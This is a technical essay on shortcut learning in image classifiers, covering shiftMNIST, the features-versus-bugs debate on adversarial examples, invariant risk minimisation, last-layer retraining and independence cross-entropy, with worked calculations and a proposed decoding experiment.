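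The third view may apply to more than pixels planted by experimenters. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs also contain predictive features that people don't use.

They define a feature f as a function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.2 and an invisible change can shift f by 0.5 in either direction. The attacker can then push the average down to −0.3, so the feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards it anyway, because it helps predict the labels.

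To test whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Alter the photograph very slightly, until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

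They chose the target classes in two ways. In one version the target was random, so the visible object was almost useless for predicting the new label. In the other, all images of one class received the same new label, so every dog became a "cat". The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
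| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed targets resembles shiftMNIST in that the visible object and the faint alteration both predict the training label, and the two are separated only in the test. A network that had learned "dogs are called cats" would get almost every unaltered photograph wrong, so an accuracy of 43.7% means that the network had learned a good deal from features too faint for people to see. Unlike the pixel in shiftMNIST, though, these features also predict the correct class in ordinary images, so relying on them raised the test score.

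Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, in the sense that these features are wrong only by a human idea of similarity. The finding also fits a broader principle from research on distribution shift, which is that models fail when they rely on superficial correlations that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. On that account, a small adversarial perturbation is a worst-case distribution shift, and removing the pixel from shiftMNIST is another shift of the same general kind.

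### Features or bugs?

The altered images in this experiment come from a trained network, so they might simply pass on what that network learned. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* makes this objection and argues that a network can learn from wrong labels even without the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the new network can have a different architecture, so it can't be copying the old one's weights and must be learning the features the old network used, as they had claimed. They concede that traces of visible features can account for a small part of the accuracy when the targets are random.

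Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples exploit peculiarities of one trained classifier rather than features of the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how many adversarial examples are of this kind and how many exploit features of the data. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in the random seed. If an alteration also changed the other networks' outputs, it had probably changed a predictive feature of the data. If those outputs hardly changed, Crawford and colleagues called the alteration an adversarial bug.

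They measured the reaction as a share of the usual difference between two natural images from the classes concerned. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the table shows how many successful attacks produced a reaction below 10%:

| Largest change to any pixel value | Attacks with almost no effect on the other networks |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

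So the weakest successful attacks are mostly bugs, while stronger ones nearly always change features that other networks also use. The 10% threshold is a convenient cutoff, and Crawford and colleagues expect a gradual transition between the two kinds.

They also repeated the relabelling experiment. Accuracy was 62.0% with random targets, close to the original figure, and 33.4% with fixed targets, ten points below the original. When they built the training sets from attacks designed not to affect the other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance level, so a new network evidently learns almost nothing about the classes from bugs.

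This limits what the third view covers. A bug doesn't help a network fit the training data, so an error caused by one can't be justified as the use of a predictive feature. The class-coding pixel is clearly predictive, since every network trained on shiftMNIST receives it and can lower its loss by using it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares classifiers trained on labels with networks trained on other objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features that were useful under one objective were not useful under the others, and adversarial examples rarely transferred between networks trained on different objectives. Whether a feature is useful therefore seems to depend on the learning task as well as the images.

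### Would a careful learner use both?

A defender of the first view can reply that the strokes were available during training. When it is unclear which feature will last, a careful learner would learn both and so pass the test without the pixel. The hypothetical network with perfect stroke scores does this.

The reply is that a network that uses every predictive feature also uses the pixel. That same hypothetical network gives the pixel much more weight than the strokes, so if we moved the pixel to the position for another class, the network would choose that class every time. Giving the two features equal weight would only produce a tie. This problem actually arises in textured shiftMNIST, where the test backgrounds usually contradict the strokes. A network that used every predictive feature would also use the faint ones that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

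The reply is therefore good when the shift removes the cue, and a loss that encouraged networks to learn both features could then help. When the cue points to the wrong class, the learner needs information about which feature to use, and the original training images don't contain it.

### Information that would decide

One remedy is to move the pixel to a random class's position each time the network trains on an image, so that the network can lower the loss only by using the strokes. But whoever sets this up must already know that the pixel is irrelevant.

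The other remedy is to collect training data from several sources or conditions, called environments, across which the misleading correlation changes. A feature whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them is more likely to be the intended one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that researchers often discard the information about which environment each example came from. For example, mixing MNIST's two groups of writers hid which features were stable across the groups.

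Their test case is Colored MNIST, the two-class set of red and green digits on which Pezeshki and colleagues later tried spectral decoupling. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a random quarter of the labels, and the colour matches the final label more often in some environments than in others:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
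| Classify by digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If we pool the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the digit 75%, so a network that minimises its training loss should follow the colour. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms this is a structural failure, unlike the one on shiftMNIST, because a network has to give up some training accuracy to ignore the colour. If we keep the environments apart, we can see that only the digit is equally reliable in both.

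### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this comparison into a training objective. It looks for a representation Φ of the image, such that a single classifier w on top of Φ is the best possible one in every training environment at once. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), provided that w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each e.

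This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It treats Φ as the whole network, multiplies its output by a number w fixed at 1, and asks whether a slightly different w would lower the loss in any environment:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

A larger λ puts more weight on invariance.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, one for the digit group and one for the colour. Each input is +1 or −1, as is the label Y. Under the squared loss ½(output − Y)², the best output for a rule that uses only the colour is 0.6 times the colour input in the first environment and 0.8 times in the second. For a rule that uses only the digit group, it is 0.5 times the digit input in both environments.

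Suppose the colour rule uses the compromise value 0.7. Its losses in the two environments are 0.325 and 0.185, a total of 0.51. The digit rule has a loss of 0.375 in each environment, a total of 0.75, so ordinary training selects the colour rule. But the colour rule's slopes are +0.07 and −0.07, which add a penalty of 0.0098λ, while the digit rule has no penalty because its slopes are zero. When λ is above about 24.5, the digit rule has the lower sum of loss and penalty.

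Arjovsky and colleagues' results with small neural networks went the same way:

| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible digit rule | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network's training accuracy exceeded the 85% achievable from colour alone, probably because it memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM's accuracy was nearly 17 points lower than the ordinary network's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test. Removing the colour worked better still, but that again requires knowing that colour is the problem.

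### Later criticism

Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM settings behind the 66.9% result by looking at accuracy in all three environments, including the test one. Choosing settings from the training environments alone is difficult, because a network that follows the colour does better on them. When Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with random settings, IRMv1 still clearly beat ordinary training on test loss. But the network that best met the IRMv1 objective in training did worse in the test than a constant output of zero.

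They also found a flaw in the approximation. In a variant where the digit is right 90% of the time and colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other, the exact IRM objective selects the digit rule, but IRMv1 with a very large λ selects a predictor that uses colour even more than ordinary training does. It is overconfident when digit and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. These errors cancel, so rescaling the output would not lower the loss in either environment, and the penalty is zero. When the colour is reversed, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the digit rule. All three predictors still give the same answers in this variant, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence.

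Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments IRM needs. In their linear model, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than dimensions in which the misleading features vary. Colored MNIST has two environments and one such dimension, colour, but photographs could have hundreds of these dimensions. For non-linear models, they proved that a predictor can nearly satisfy a penalised form of IRM in training and still behave like an ordinary network in a sufficiently different environment.

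IRM has shown little advantage in broader comparisons. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets, using a test suite they called DomainBed. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. *ERM++* (2023) reported that, with further tuning, ordinary training beat all the recent methods on DomainBed.

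*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces DomainBed's Colored MNIST accuracies, which are 51.5% for ordinary training and 52.0% for IRM. Each is an average over three tests, with a different environment held out each time, so a figure near 50% need not mean the network was guessing. A network that learned the best rule for the two training environments would score about 75%, 75% and 10% in the three tests, an average of 53.3%, while one that classified by digit would average 75%. IRM therefore seems to have gained almost nothing in the third test, the only one where it was needed.

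IRM would not solve shiftMNIST either if we only divided the training images into two groups. The pixel identifies the label perfectly in both groups, so a classifier that uses only the pixel has a loss close to zero in each and satisfies the invariance condition just as well as one that uses the strokes. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports what may be an example of this. In its experiment, each label had two colours, whose proportions varied between environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a network trained on grey images did perfectly. If no two labels shared a colour, colour still identified the label in every environment.

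The environments have to differ in what the cue indicates, or at least in whether it is present. Training images without the pixel would encourage a network to learn the strokes, but it could still use the pixel wherever one appeared. To discourage that, some training images would need a pixel that indicates the wrong digit.

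## Is the digit missing from the representation, or present and unused?

A network that classifies by the pixel and gets plain digits wrong could be failing at several points between the image and the answer. Some hidden layer may respond almost identically to a 3 and an 8, so no later layer can distinguish them. The hidden layers may still distinguish a 3 from an 8 while the logits do not. Or the logits may respond to the strokes but respond far more to something else.

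The phrase "invariant representation" can mean that the digit is lost or only that it is unused, depending on which layer counts as the representation. Jacobsen and colleagues use such language loosely when they write in their abstract that one can change an image's class-specific content "without changing the hidden activations". But in an invertible network, two different images always differ in some activations at every layer. Only the logits stayed the same, so the metamers from this network show that content can go unused, not that it is lost. If the digit is merely outweighed, the logits still vary with it, although the decision may not.

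The excessive-invariance account therefore holds only if the digit is lost or unread. An outweighed digit fits well with the view that networks follow the strongest signal, since the digit in the linear example still supplied a tenth of the margin. But simplicity bias and gradient starvation could also keep a network from ever developing good stroke detectors, and its hidden layers might then reveal little more about the digit than those of an untrained network. The third view, that the training data is at fault, gives no prediction here, because all of these networks could fit the training images equally well.

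The ResNet's error of 73.80% on binary shiftMNIST doesn't by itself show whether the digit is missing from the representation or present but outweighed by the pixel. Removing the pixel leaves the strokes without a competitor, but its absence can itself cause errors. The hypothetical network that adds 10 points for the pixel to a stroke score between −1 and 1 could also add a constant 3 points to the logit for the digit 1. This does no harm during training, because the pixel's 10 points always decide the answer. Without the pixel, the logit for 1 is never below 2 and the others are never above 1, so the network always answers "1" and is right about 11% of the time. Yet if its stroke scores are good, subtracting 3 from that logit would let it classify digits very accurately.

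### What the nuisance variables contain

Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether information about the digit is also present outside the logits. They trained their invertible network on ordinary MNIST with cross-entropy, then trained a separate small three-layer network to classify the digit from the nuisance variables alone. It got 0.34% of the test digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for the logits. On 10,000 test images, that is 34 errors against 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

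An invertible network retains all information about the digit, at least in exact arithmetic, because its outputs together determine the image. Any invariance must therefore come from the readout, which uses only the ten logits.

The result is also less surprising than it looks, because the nuisance variables are 774 of the 784 outputs, and blacking out ten pixels of an MNIST image would rarely make it illegible. An untrained invertible network might leave just as much of the digit in its nuisance variables, but the table of results doesn't include one for comparison. The digit could be identified about equally well from the logits, so the network held the same information in both places.

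The two-spheres problem gives a clearer case of information that is present but unused. Jacobsen and colleagues also trained an invertible network on it, and both the logits and a classifier on the nuisance variables reached 100% accuracy. Using metameric sampling, they found a plane in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the class predicted by the logits. The classifier on the nuisance variables detected the move, so those variables held information about the radius that the logits did not use.

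Ordinary networks can lose information. Many use the ReLU activation function, which replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −5 become indistinguishable. Pooling also discards detail. We cannot tell from the search for metamers on an ordinary ResNet whether such steps had removed the object, because the search matched only the logits. The hidden layers could still have responded very differently to the two images.

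### Reading unused features from hidden layers

To find out what a hidden layer contains, researchers freeze a trained network, record the layer's activations and train a simple, usually linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict a feature from them. In the decoder's training images, the cue must not predict the label, or the decoder could succeed by using the cue. Researchers also need to compare its accuracy with that of a decoder trained on an untrained network's activations, because even random layers preserve much of the information in the image.

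Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used this baseline with two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Each artificial image showed a shape with a texture and a colour, and the training images had seven options for each feature. A decoder could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and could read shape and texture better than chance.

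They then trained networks on images in which two features always went together, so that either one was enough to predict the label. One feature was always much easier to decode than the other. When shape and colour went together, colour could be decoded almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. In two of AlexNet's upper layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training. Similarly, when shape and texture went together, texture was harder to decode than shape.

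The networks favoured the feature that was easier to decode before training, which supports the view that they rely on the more accessible feature. But a feature that receives no training signal should stay about as decodable as it was at the start. Shape became less decodable, so learning the colour must have removed some of the shape information that the random layers had passed on. This loss is closer to what the excessive-invariance account describes, although Hermann and Lampinen found that unused features often remained partly decodable.

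In another experiment, they separated the raw input from the feature that a network must compute from it. Each input was a string of 32 bits. An easy, linear rule predicted the label from the first half. A rule based on exclusive-or (XOR), which for two bits is 1 only when they differ, predicted the label from the second half with 90% accuracy. A small fully connected network relied more on the easy rule even when that rule was only 80% accurate.

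A decoder could reliably read the XOR feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and a non-linear decoder did little better. Yet the value of a single input bit was still readable about 80% of the time, even when it came from a half that did not help to predict the label. These findings are compatible because errors compound. If a decoder recovers each of two bits 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get their XOR right only

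0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the time. A layer can therefore keep much of the input and still make a particular combination hard to recover. Handwritten digits lie somewhere between the two rules. A linear classifier on the raw pixels reads most of them, but the difficult ones depend on how the strokes combine.

### Replacing only the last layer

If the hidden layers still contain the digit, a new last layer should be able to use it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally, discarded the last layer and froze the rest. They fitted a new last layer on a smaller set of images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. They reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and cue.

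One of their datasets was a version of coloured MNIST with five classes of two digits each, and a colour associated with each class. They trained a small convolutional network from random weights:

| Training images with the colour for their class | Worst-group accuracy, original last layer | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

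The last row is the closest to shiftMNIST, because colour and digit each identify the class perfectly. The network failed completely on at least one group, but a linear classifier could recover most digits from its hidden layers, so information about the digit was still present. The classifier's 77.3% is 17 points below the 94.5% that ordinary training reached when colour was unrelated to the class. This gap suggests that the hidden layers represented digits less well than they would have without the colour cue. The results don't include an untrained network, so random features may account for part of the 77.3%.

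Kirichenko and colleagues did run a control for another experiment, based on stacked images from Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed one of a harder pair of classes (7 and 9, coat and dress, or car and truck). When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks again relied on the top half, with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. For the control, the researchers trained a network on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves.

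This control network reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles, although it had never trained on any of them. A network trained on both halves reached about 99% on the digits but did no better than the control on the clothes and vehicles, so there is no sign that it had learned anything about them. When the halves disagreed in 1% of the training images, the networks beat the control on all three pairs. A perfect cue like the pixel in shiftMNIST is therefore the hardest case for the claim that networks learn the unused feature anyway.

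Training a new last layer can't show whether the original logits didn't depend on the digit or depended on it but were influenced more by other features, because it replaces those logits. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, allows a more direct test. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network's logits therefore already depended on the bird, but the background had outweighed it.

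The logits fit this description. In a network trained on Waterbirds, the logits for a complete image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and those for the background alone. The linear example also adds the contributions of the pixel and the digit.

Removing the pixel from shiftMNIST produces no such recovery, which may be partly because the network was not pretrained. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained only a new last layer on a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the whole network first trained on Waterbirds, so most of what it needed to recognise the birds had come from ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, a new last layer reached only 53.9%, though Waterbirds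 has just 4,800 training images. On the much larger CelebA dataset, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender, a network that started from random weights improved from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new last layer.

Izmailov and colleagues also examined group DRO, a training method that uses labels for the cue to reduce the loss on the group where it is highest. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 90.6%. After both networks received a new last layer, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points after the last layers were replaced. These methods seem to have mainly improved how the last layer weighted its inputs, and the hidden layers had learned the intended features with ordinary training.

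This is good evidence that a network can represent a useful feature but make little use of it, at least when the cue has exceptions and the network is pretrained. It is also consistent with the third view, because training the new last layer requires labelled images in which the cue fails.

### What remains after training on one-pixel shortcuts

The test most similar to shiftMNIST uses Wu and colleagues' altered CIFAR-10 photographs, in which one recoloured pixel identifies the class. They compared activations after the first convolution of two ResNet-18s and reported that the one trained with the shortcut extracted far fewer features of the object and was less active. If so, the network starts losing information about the object at the first layer.

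A picture of weak activations does not establish that the digit is missing from the representation. If a layer's activations shrink to a hundredth of their size, a decoder can recover the same information by making its weights a hundred times larger. Whether the digit is missing depends on how well a decoder can use the activations to tell the classes apart.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, measured this. They trained networks on the one-pixel data for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved the weights after each one. For every saved version, they fitted a new last layer on 5,000 unaltered photographs. The table gives the best accuracy on unaltered test photographs, along with the result for an untrained network given the same treatment:

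| Network | Untrained | Trained with the pixel, best version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 35.97% | 47.70% |
| VGG-16 | 35.69% | 39.63% |
| GoogLeNet | 48.08% | 52.02% |
| Vision transformer | 37.40% | 56.04% |

The ResNet-18 scored 15.35% with its original last layer, so its hidden layers contained information that this layer did not use properly. But a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered photographs reached 94.37%. With the new last layer, the shortcut network's score was only a fifth of the way from the untrained baseline to that level, and for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet the gain over random features was only 4 points. Most of what a network normally learns about these objects was missing, or at least a linear classifier could not recover it.

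Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the networks did, because each is the highest test result among many saved versions. For most of the altered datasets that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues studied, the peak came early in training. This suggests that the networks learned something about the objects and later lost some of it, as Monin's networks did with digits.

The altered images still contained features that a network could use to classify unaltered photographs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the altered images, removed the ten directions in pixel space that it relied on, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the resulting images. The ResNet-18 classified 87.94% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 90.16% when they applied the same procedure to unaltered training images.

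The decoding results partly support Wu and colleagues' picture. The object is much harder to decode than after ordinary training, but some information about it remains. The decoders were given only the final features, so their results don't show whether the damage begins in the first layer. The contrast with coloured MNIST may depend on how difficult the unused feature is to learn, because networks trained on the stacked images also learned about digits but apparently not about cars and trucks. If so, more of the digit should survive on shiftMNIST than of the object in the one-pixel photographs.

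### Why different internal states are not enough

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in transformers that predict the next word or word fragment in a text, different input texts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last position. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective. The proof might seem to show that networks lose no information about their inputs.

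The proof starts with two different texts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set. They also show that this probability stays zero after a finite number of ordinary training steps.

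The theorem does not carry over directly to the image networks discussed here. It requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that rounding numbers to a few values can also make two states coincide. But even where the theorem applies, an injective network can be almost invariant. Suppose a layer computes

h = p + 0.000000001 × d

where p is the digit that the pixel indicates and d is the digit that the strokes show, both from 0 to 9. Every combination of p and d gives a different h, so in exact arithmetic we could recover both. Changing the pixel from 3 to 8 moves h by 5, while changing the strokes from 3 to 8 moves it by 0.000000005. The slightest noise would hide the second change, and single-precision arithmetic would usually round it away.

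Nikolaou and colleagues also tested six real language models. In billions of comparisons, they found no two texts with the same state, and the smallest distances they plotted were far above their threshold of 10⁻⁶. They could reconstruct a text exactly from the hidden states at all of its positions by trying possible words one at a time until the state matched. The differences are therefore large enough for a computer to detect, but these results don't show that the network's later layers use them or that a simple decoder could sort the states by meaning.

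The same reasoning raises a problem for the information argument for excessive invariance. If every test image produces even slightly different logits, the logits determine the image and hence its label. Their exact mutual information with the label is then the full 3.32 bits, even in a network that misclassifies 73.80% of the digits. Exact mutual information can't distinguish a digit that is nearly lost from one that is easy to read, so the comparison has to measure what a decoder of limited power can recover.

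### A test on shiftMNIST

None of these decoding studies used shiftMNIST itself, but the experiment would be cheap:

1. Train the ResNet on binary shiftMNIST with cross-entropy, using many random seeds, and save the weights throughout training.
2. Prepare three networks of the same design for comparison. Leave one untrained, train one on plain MNIST, and train one on images where the pixel gives the label but the digit is random.
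3. Freeze all the networks and fit decoders for the digit at each hidden layer and at the logits, using plain digits that none of the networks has seen.
4. Compare the decoders on the plain test digits.

The network with random digits plays the same role as the top-half control in the stacked-image experiment. It shows how much of the digit survives in a network that had no reason to learn it. The three possibilities then predict different results:

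| The digit is | Decoder on the hidden layers | Decoder on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | no better than with random digits | no better than with random digits |
| Unread | close to plain MNIST | no better than with random digits |
| Outweighed | close to plain MNIST | close to plain MNIST |

If the decoder on the logits does well, the experimenter should also subtract from each logit its average over plain digits, without fitting anything else. If that restores most of the accuracy, the network's main problem was a constant preference for certain classes when the pixel is absent, as in the example with 3 extra points.

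MNIST is so simple that a decoder can do well even with unsuitable features, which makes the results harder to interpret. A decoder fitted to the control network, which had learned only to tell 0 from 1, still reached 92.5% accuracy on 7 and 9. Fitting the decoders on fewer images, perhaps ten per digit, would make differences between the networks easier to see. Repeating the experiment with Fashion-MNIST would show whether the answer depends on how hard the unused feature is.

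The ResNet's 26.20% accuracy shows that some information about the digit reaches its logits, so the result will probably fall between the rows of the table. The saved weights would then help to explain any shortfall in the hidden layers. If the digit never becomes much more readable than in the untrained network, the pixel has prevented the network from learning it, as gradient starvation predicts. If the digit becomes readable and then fades, or falls below the untrained level, training has made the hidden layers more invariant to it.

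## Does a loss that uses all the label information solve the problem?

If networks neglect the strokes because cross-entropy does not penalise this, a better loss should help even with the same training images. Jacobsen and colleagues designed independence cross-entropy for this purpose. Like ordinary cross-entropy, it rewards an invertible network for having label information in its logits z_s. It also penalises label information left in the nuisance variables z_n, so the network can no longer encode the pixel in z_s and the strokes in z_n without increasing the loss.

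### Independence cross-entropy step by step

The loss needs a second, smaller network, the nuisance classifier, which predicts the label from z_n alone. Let θ be the weights of the invertible network and θ_nc the weights of the nuisance classifier. For an image with label y, the objective is

min over θ, max over θ_nc: −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n)

where p and q are the probabilities that the logits and the nuisance classifier give to the correct label. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the nuisance classifier's cross-entropy with its sign reversed.

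The weights θ_nc appear only in the second term, so maximising over them trains the nuisance classifier in the usual way. The weights θ affect both terms, because the invertible network produces both the logits z_s and the nuisance variables z_n. Minimising over θ makes z_s better at predicting the label and z_n worse at it.

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the objective is 0.15 − 0.32 = −0.17 bits. If the invertible network changes z_n so that q falls to 0.1, which is no better than guessing, the objective drops to 0.15 − 3.32 = −3.17 bits.

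The second term uses the same kind of lower bound as ordinary cross-entropy. Here, I(y; z_n) is at least 3.32 bits minus the nuisance classifier's average loss. Training the nuisance classifier tightens this bound, and training the invertible network lowers it. But lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the mutual information. If the nuisance classifier can only guess, the bound is zero, but if a more powerful classifier reached a loss of 1 bit on the same z_n, then z_n would still hold at least 2.32 bits about the label.

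To stabilise training and separate the two sets of variables further, Jacobsen and colleagues add a likelihood term:

−Σ_k log p_k(z_n,k) − log |det J|.

Each p_k is a bell curve whose learned centre and width are the same for every class. A nuisance variable with clearly different values for 3s and 8s would fit a single bell curve badly. J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. Its determinant measures how much the network stretches or compresses volume, and including it in the loss prevents the network from improving the fit just by squeezing its outputs together.

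Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Run a batch of images through the invertible network and split the outputs into z_s and z_n.
2. Keep θ fixed and adjust θ_nc so that the nuisance classifier predicts the labels better.
3. Keep θ_nc fixed and adjust θ to lower the whole objective, including the likelihood term.
4. Repeat with new batches, then discard the nuisance classifier and classify by the largest logit.

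### What the theorem guarantees

Jacobsen and colleagues' Theorem 6 says when the logits keep their label information after a distribution shift. Write I_train and I_shift for mutual information before and after the shift. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. I_train(y; z_n) = 0. In training, the nuisance variables hold no label information.
2. I_shift(y; z_n) ≤ I_train(y; z_n). The shift doesn't add any.
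3. I_shift(y; z_n | z_s) ≤ I_shift(y; z_n). Knowing the logits doesn't make the nuisance variables more informative about the label.

It concludes that I_shift(y; z_s) = I_train(y; x), so the logits hold all the label information that the training images held.

The proof is short. The network is invertible, so the chain rule gives

I_shift(y; x) = I_shift(y; z_s) + I_shift(y; z_n | z_s).

By the third, second and first assumptions in turn,

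I_shift(y; z_n | z_s) ≤ I_shift(y; z_n) ≤ I_train(y; z_n) = 0.

Mutual information can't be negative, so the last term of the chain rule is zero and I_shift(y; z_s) = I_shift(y; x).

The proof therefore ends with the information about the label in the shifted images, while the theorem is stated in terms of that information in the training images. The two quantities are equal if the whole image reveals as much about the label after the shift as before. They would differ if the shift also blurred the digits, or if the test set contained only five of the ten classes, because the label would then carry at most 2.32 bits.

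On binary shiftMNIST, the images hold 3.32 bits of label information with or without the pixel. If z_n holds none of this information in training, and the other two assumptions are true, the logits must still hold all 3.32 bits once the pixel is gone, and those bits could only come from the strokes.

### Assumptions about the shift

The training images can't confirm the second assumption. Suppose z_s holds the digit that the pixel indicates, and part of z_n holds the digit that the strokes show minus the digit that the pixel indicates. An additive coupling layer can do this subtraction exactly. If the network treats a missing pixel as a 0, the result is:

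| | Content of z_s | Content of z_n | Label information in z_s | Label information in z_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | pixel digit | always 0 | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| Test without the pixel | always 0 | stroke digit | 0 | 3.32 bits |

This network minimises independence cross-entropy on the training images, but its logits contain no useful information in the test. The likelihood term might favour it, since a variable that never changes in training is easy to fit with a narrow bell curve. The theorem rules out this network only by assuming that the shift won't behave this way.

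The third assumption rules out a case where z_n and z_s together determine the label but neither reveals it alone. For example, z_n could hold a random integer r from 0 to 9 that is independent of the stroke digit, while z_s holds the last digit of r plus the stroke digit.

Both examples support the third view's claim that the training data alone isn't enough. The theorem needs information about the shift, and here assumptions provide it.

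### How close the trained network came

The first assumption can be checked on a trained network. On ordinary MNIST, a classifier that used only the nuisance variables z_n had a test error of 0.34% after the network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 27.70% after it was trained with independence cross-entropy. Guessing would give an error of about 90%. The new loss had therefore removed or obscured much of the label information in z_n, but a great deal remained.

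We can convert the error into bits with Fano's inequality, a standard result. For ten equally likely classes and an error rate e, the information is at least

3.32 − h(e) − e·log₂(9)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. An error of 27.70% gives 3.32 − 0.85 − 0.88 = 1.59 bits, nearly half the total. On the training images, the error was 40.21%, which still implies about 1.1 bits. So the network hid the label better in the images it had trained on than in new ones.

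If z_n holds δ bits of label information in training, the theorem's proof only shows that the logits keep at least I_shift(y; x) − δ bits. With δ at 1.59 or more, that guarantees at most 1.73 of the 3.32 bits. The 1.59-bit figure comes from ordinary MNIST, so it could be different for the shiftMNIST networks.

Jacobsen and colleagues also repeated metameric sampling with the new loss. Swapping the nuisance variables now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. This is compatible with an error of 27.70%, because style can help predict the digit. For example, a 1 usually takes less ink than an 8, so a variable for the amount of ink would give some information about the class without containing the shape.

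The theorem would not guarantee a low error even if all its assumptions held. It concerns the information in the logits, but the network always predicts the class with the largest logit. If removing the pixel made the network classify every 3 as a 4, every 4 as a 5 and so on, the logits would still hold 3.32 bits of information about the label, but every answer would be wrong.

The remaining 34.73% error on binary shiftMNIST could come from such a misreading, from strokes left in z_n, or from a shift that moves label information between the logits and z_n. Fano's inequality, applied to the network's answers alone, implies that its logits held at least 1.3 bits of information about the plain digits.

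Switching the loss on the same invertible network lowered the error by 22.36 points, which is evidence for the first view. But the new loss added the nuisance term and the likelihood term together, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the penalty on label information. The second view can also explain the improvement, because the nuisance term keeps providing a training signal as long as the strokes are readable in z_n.

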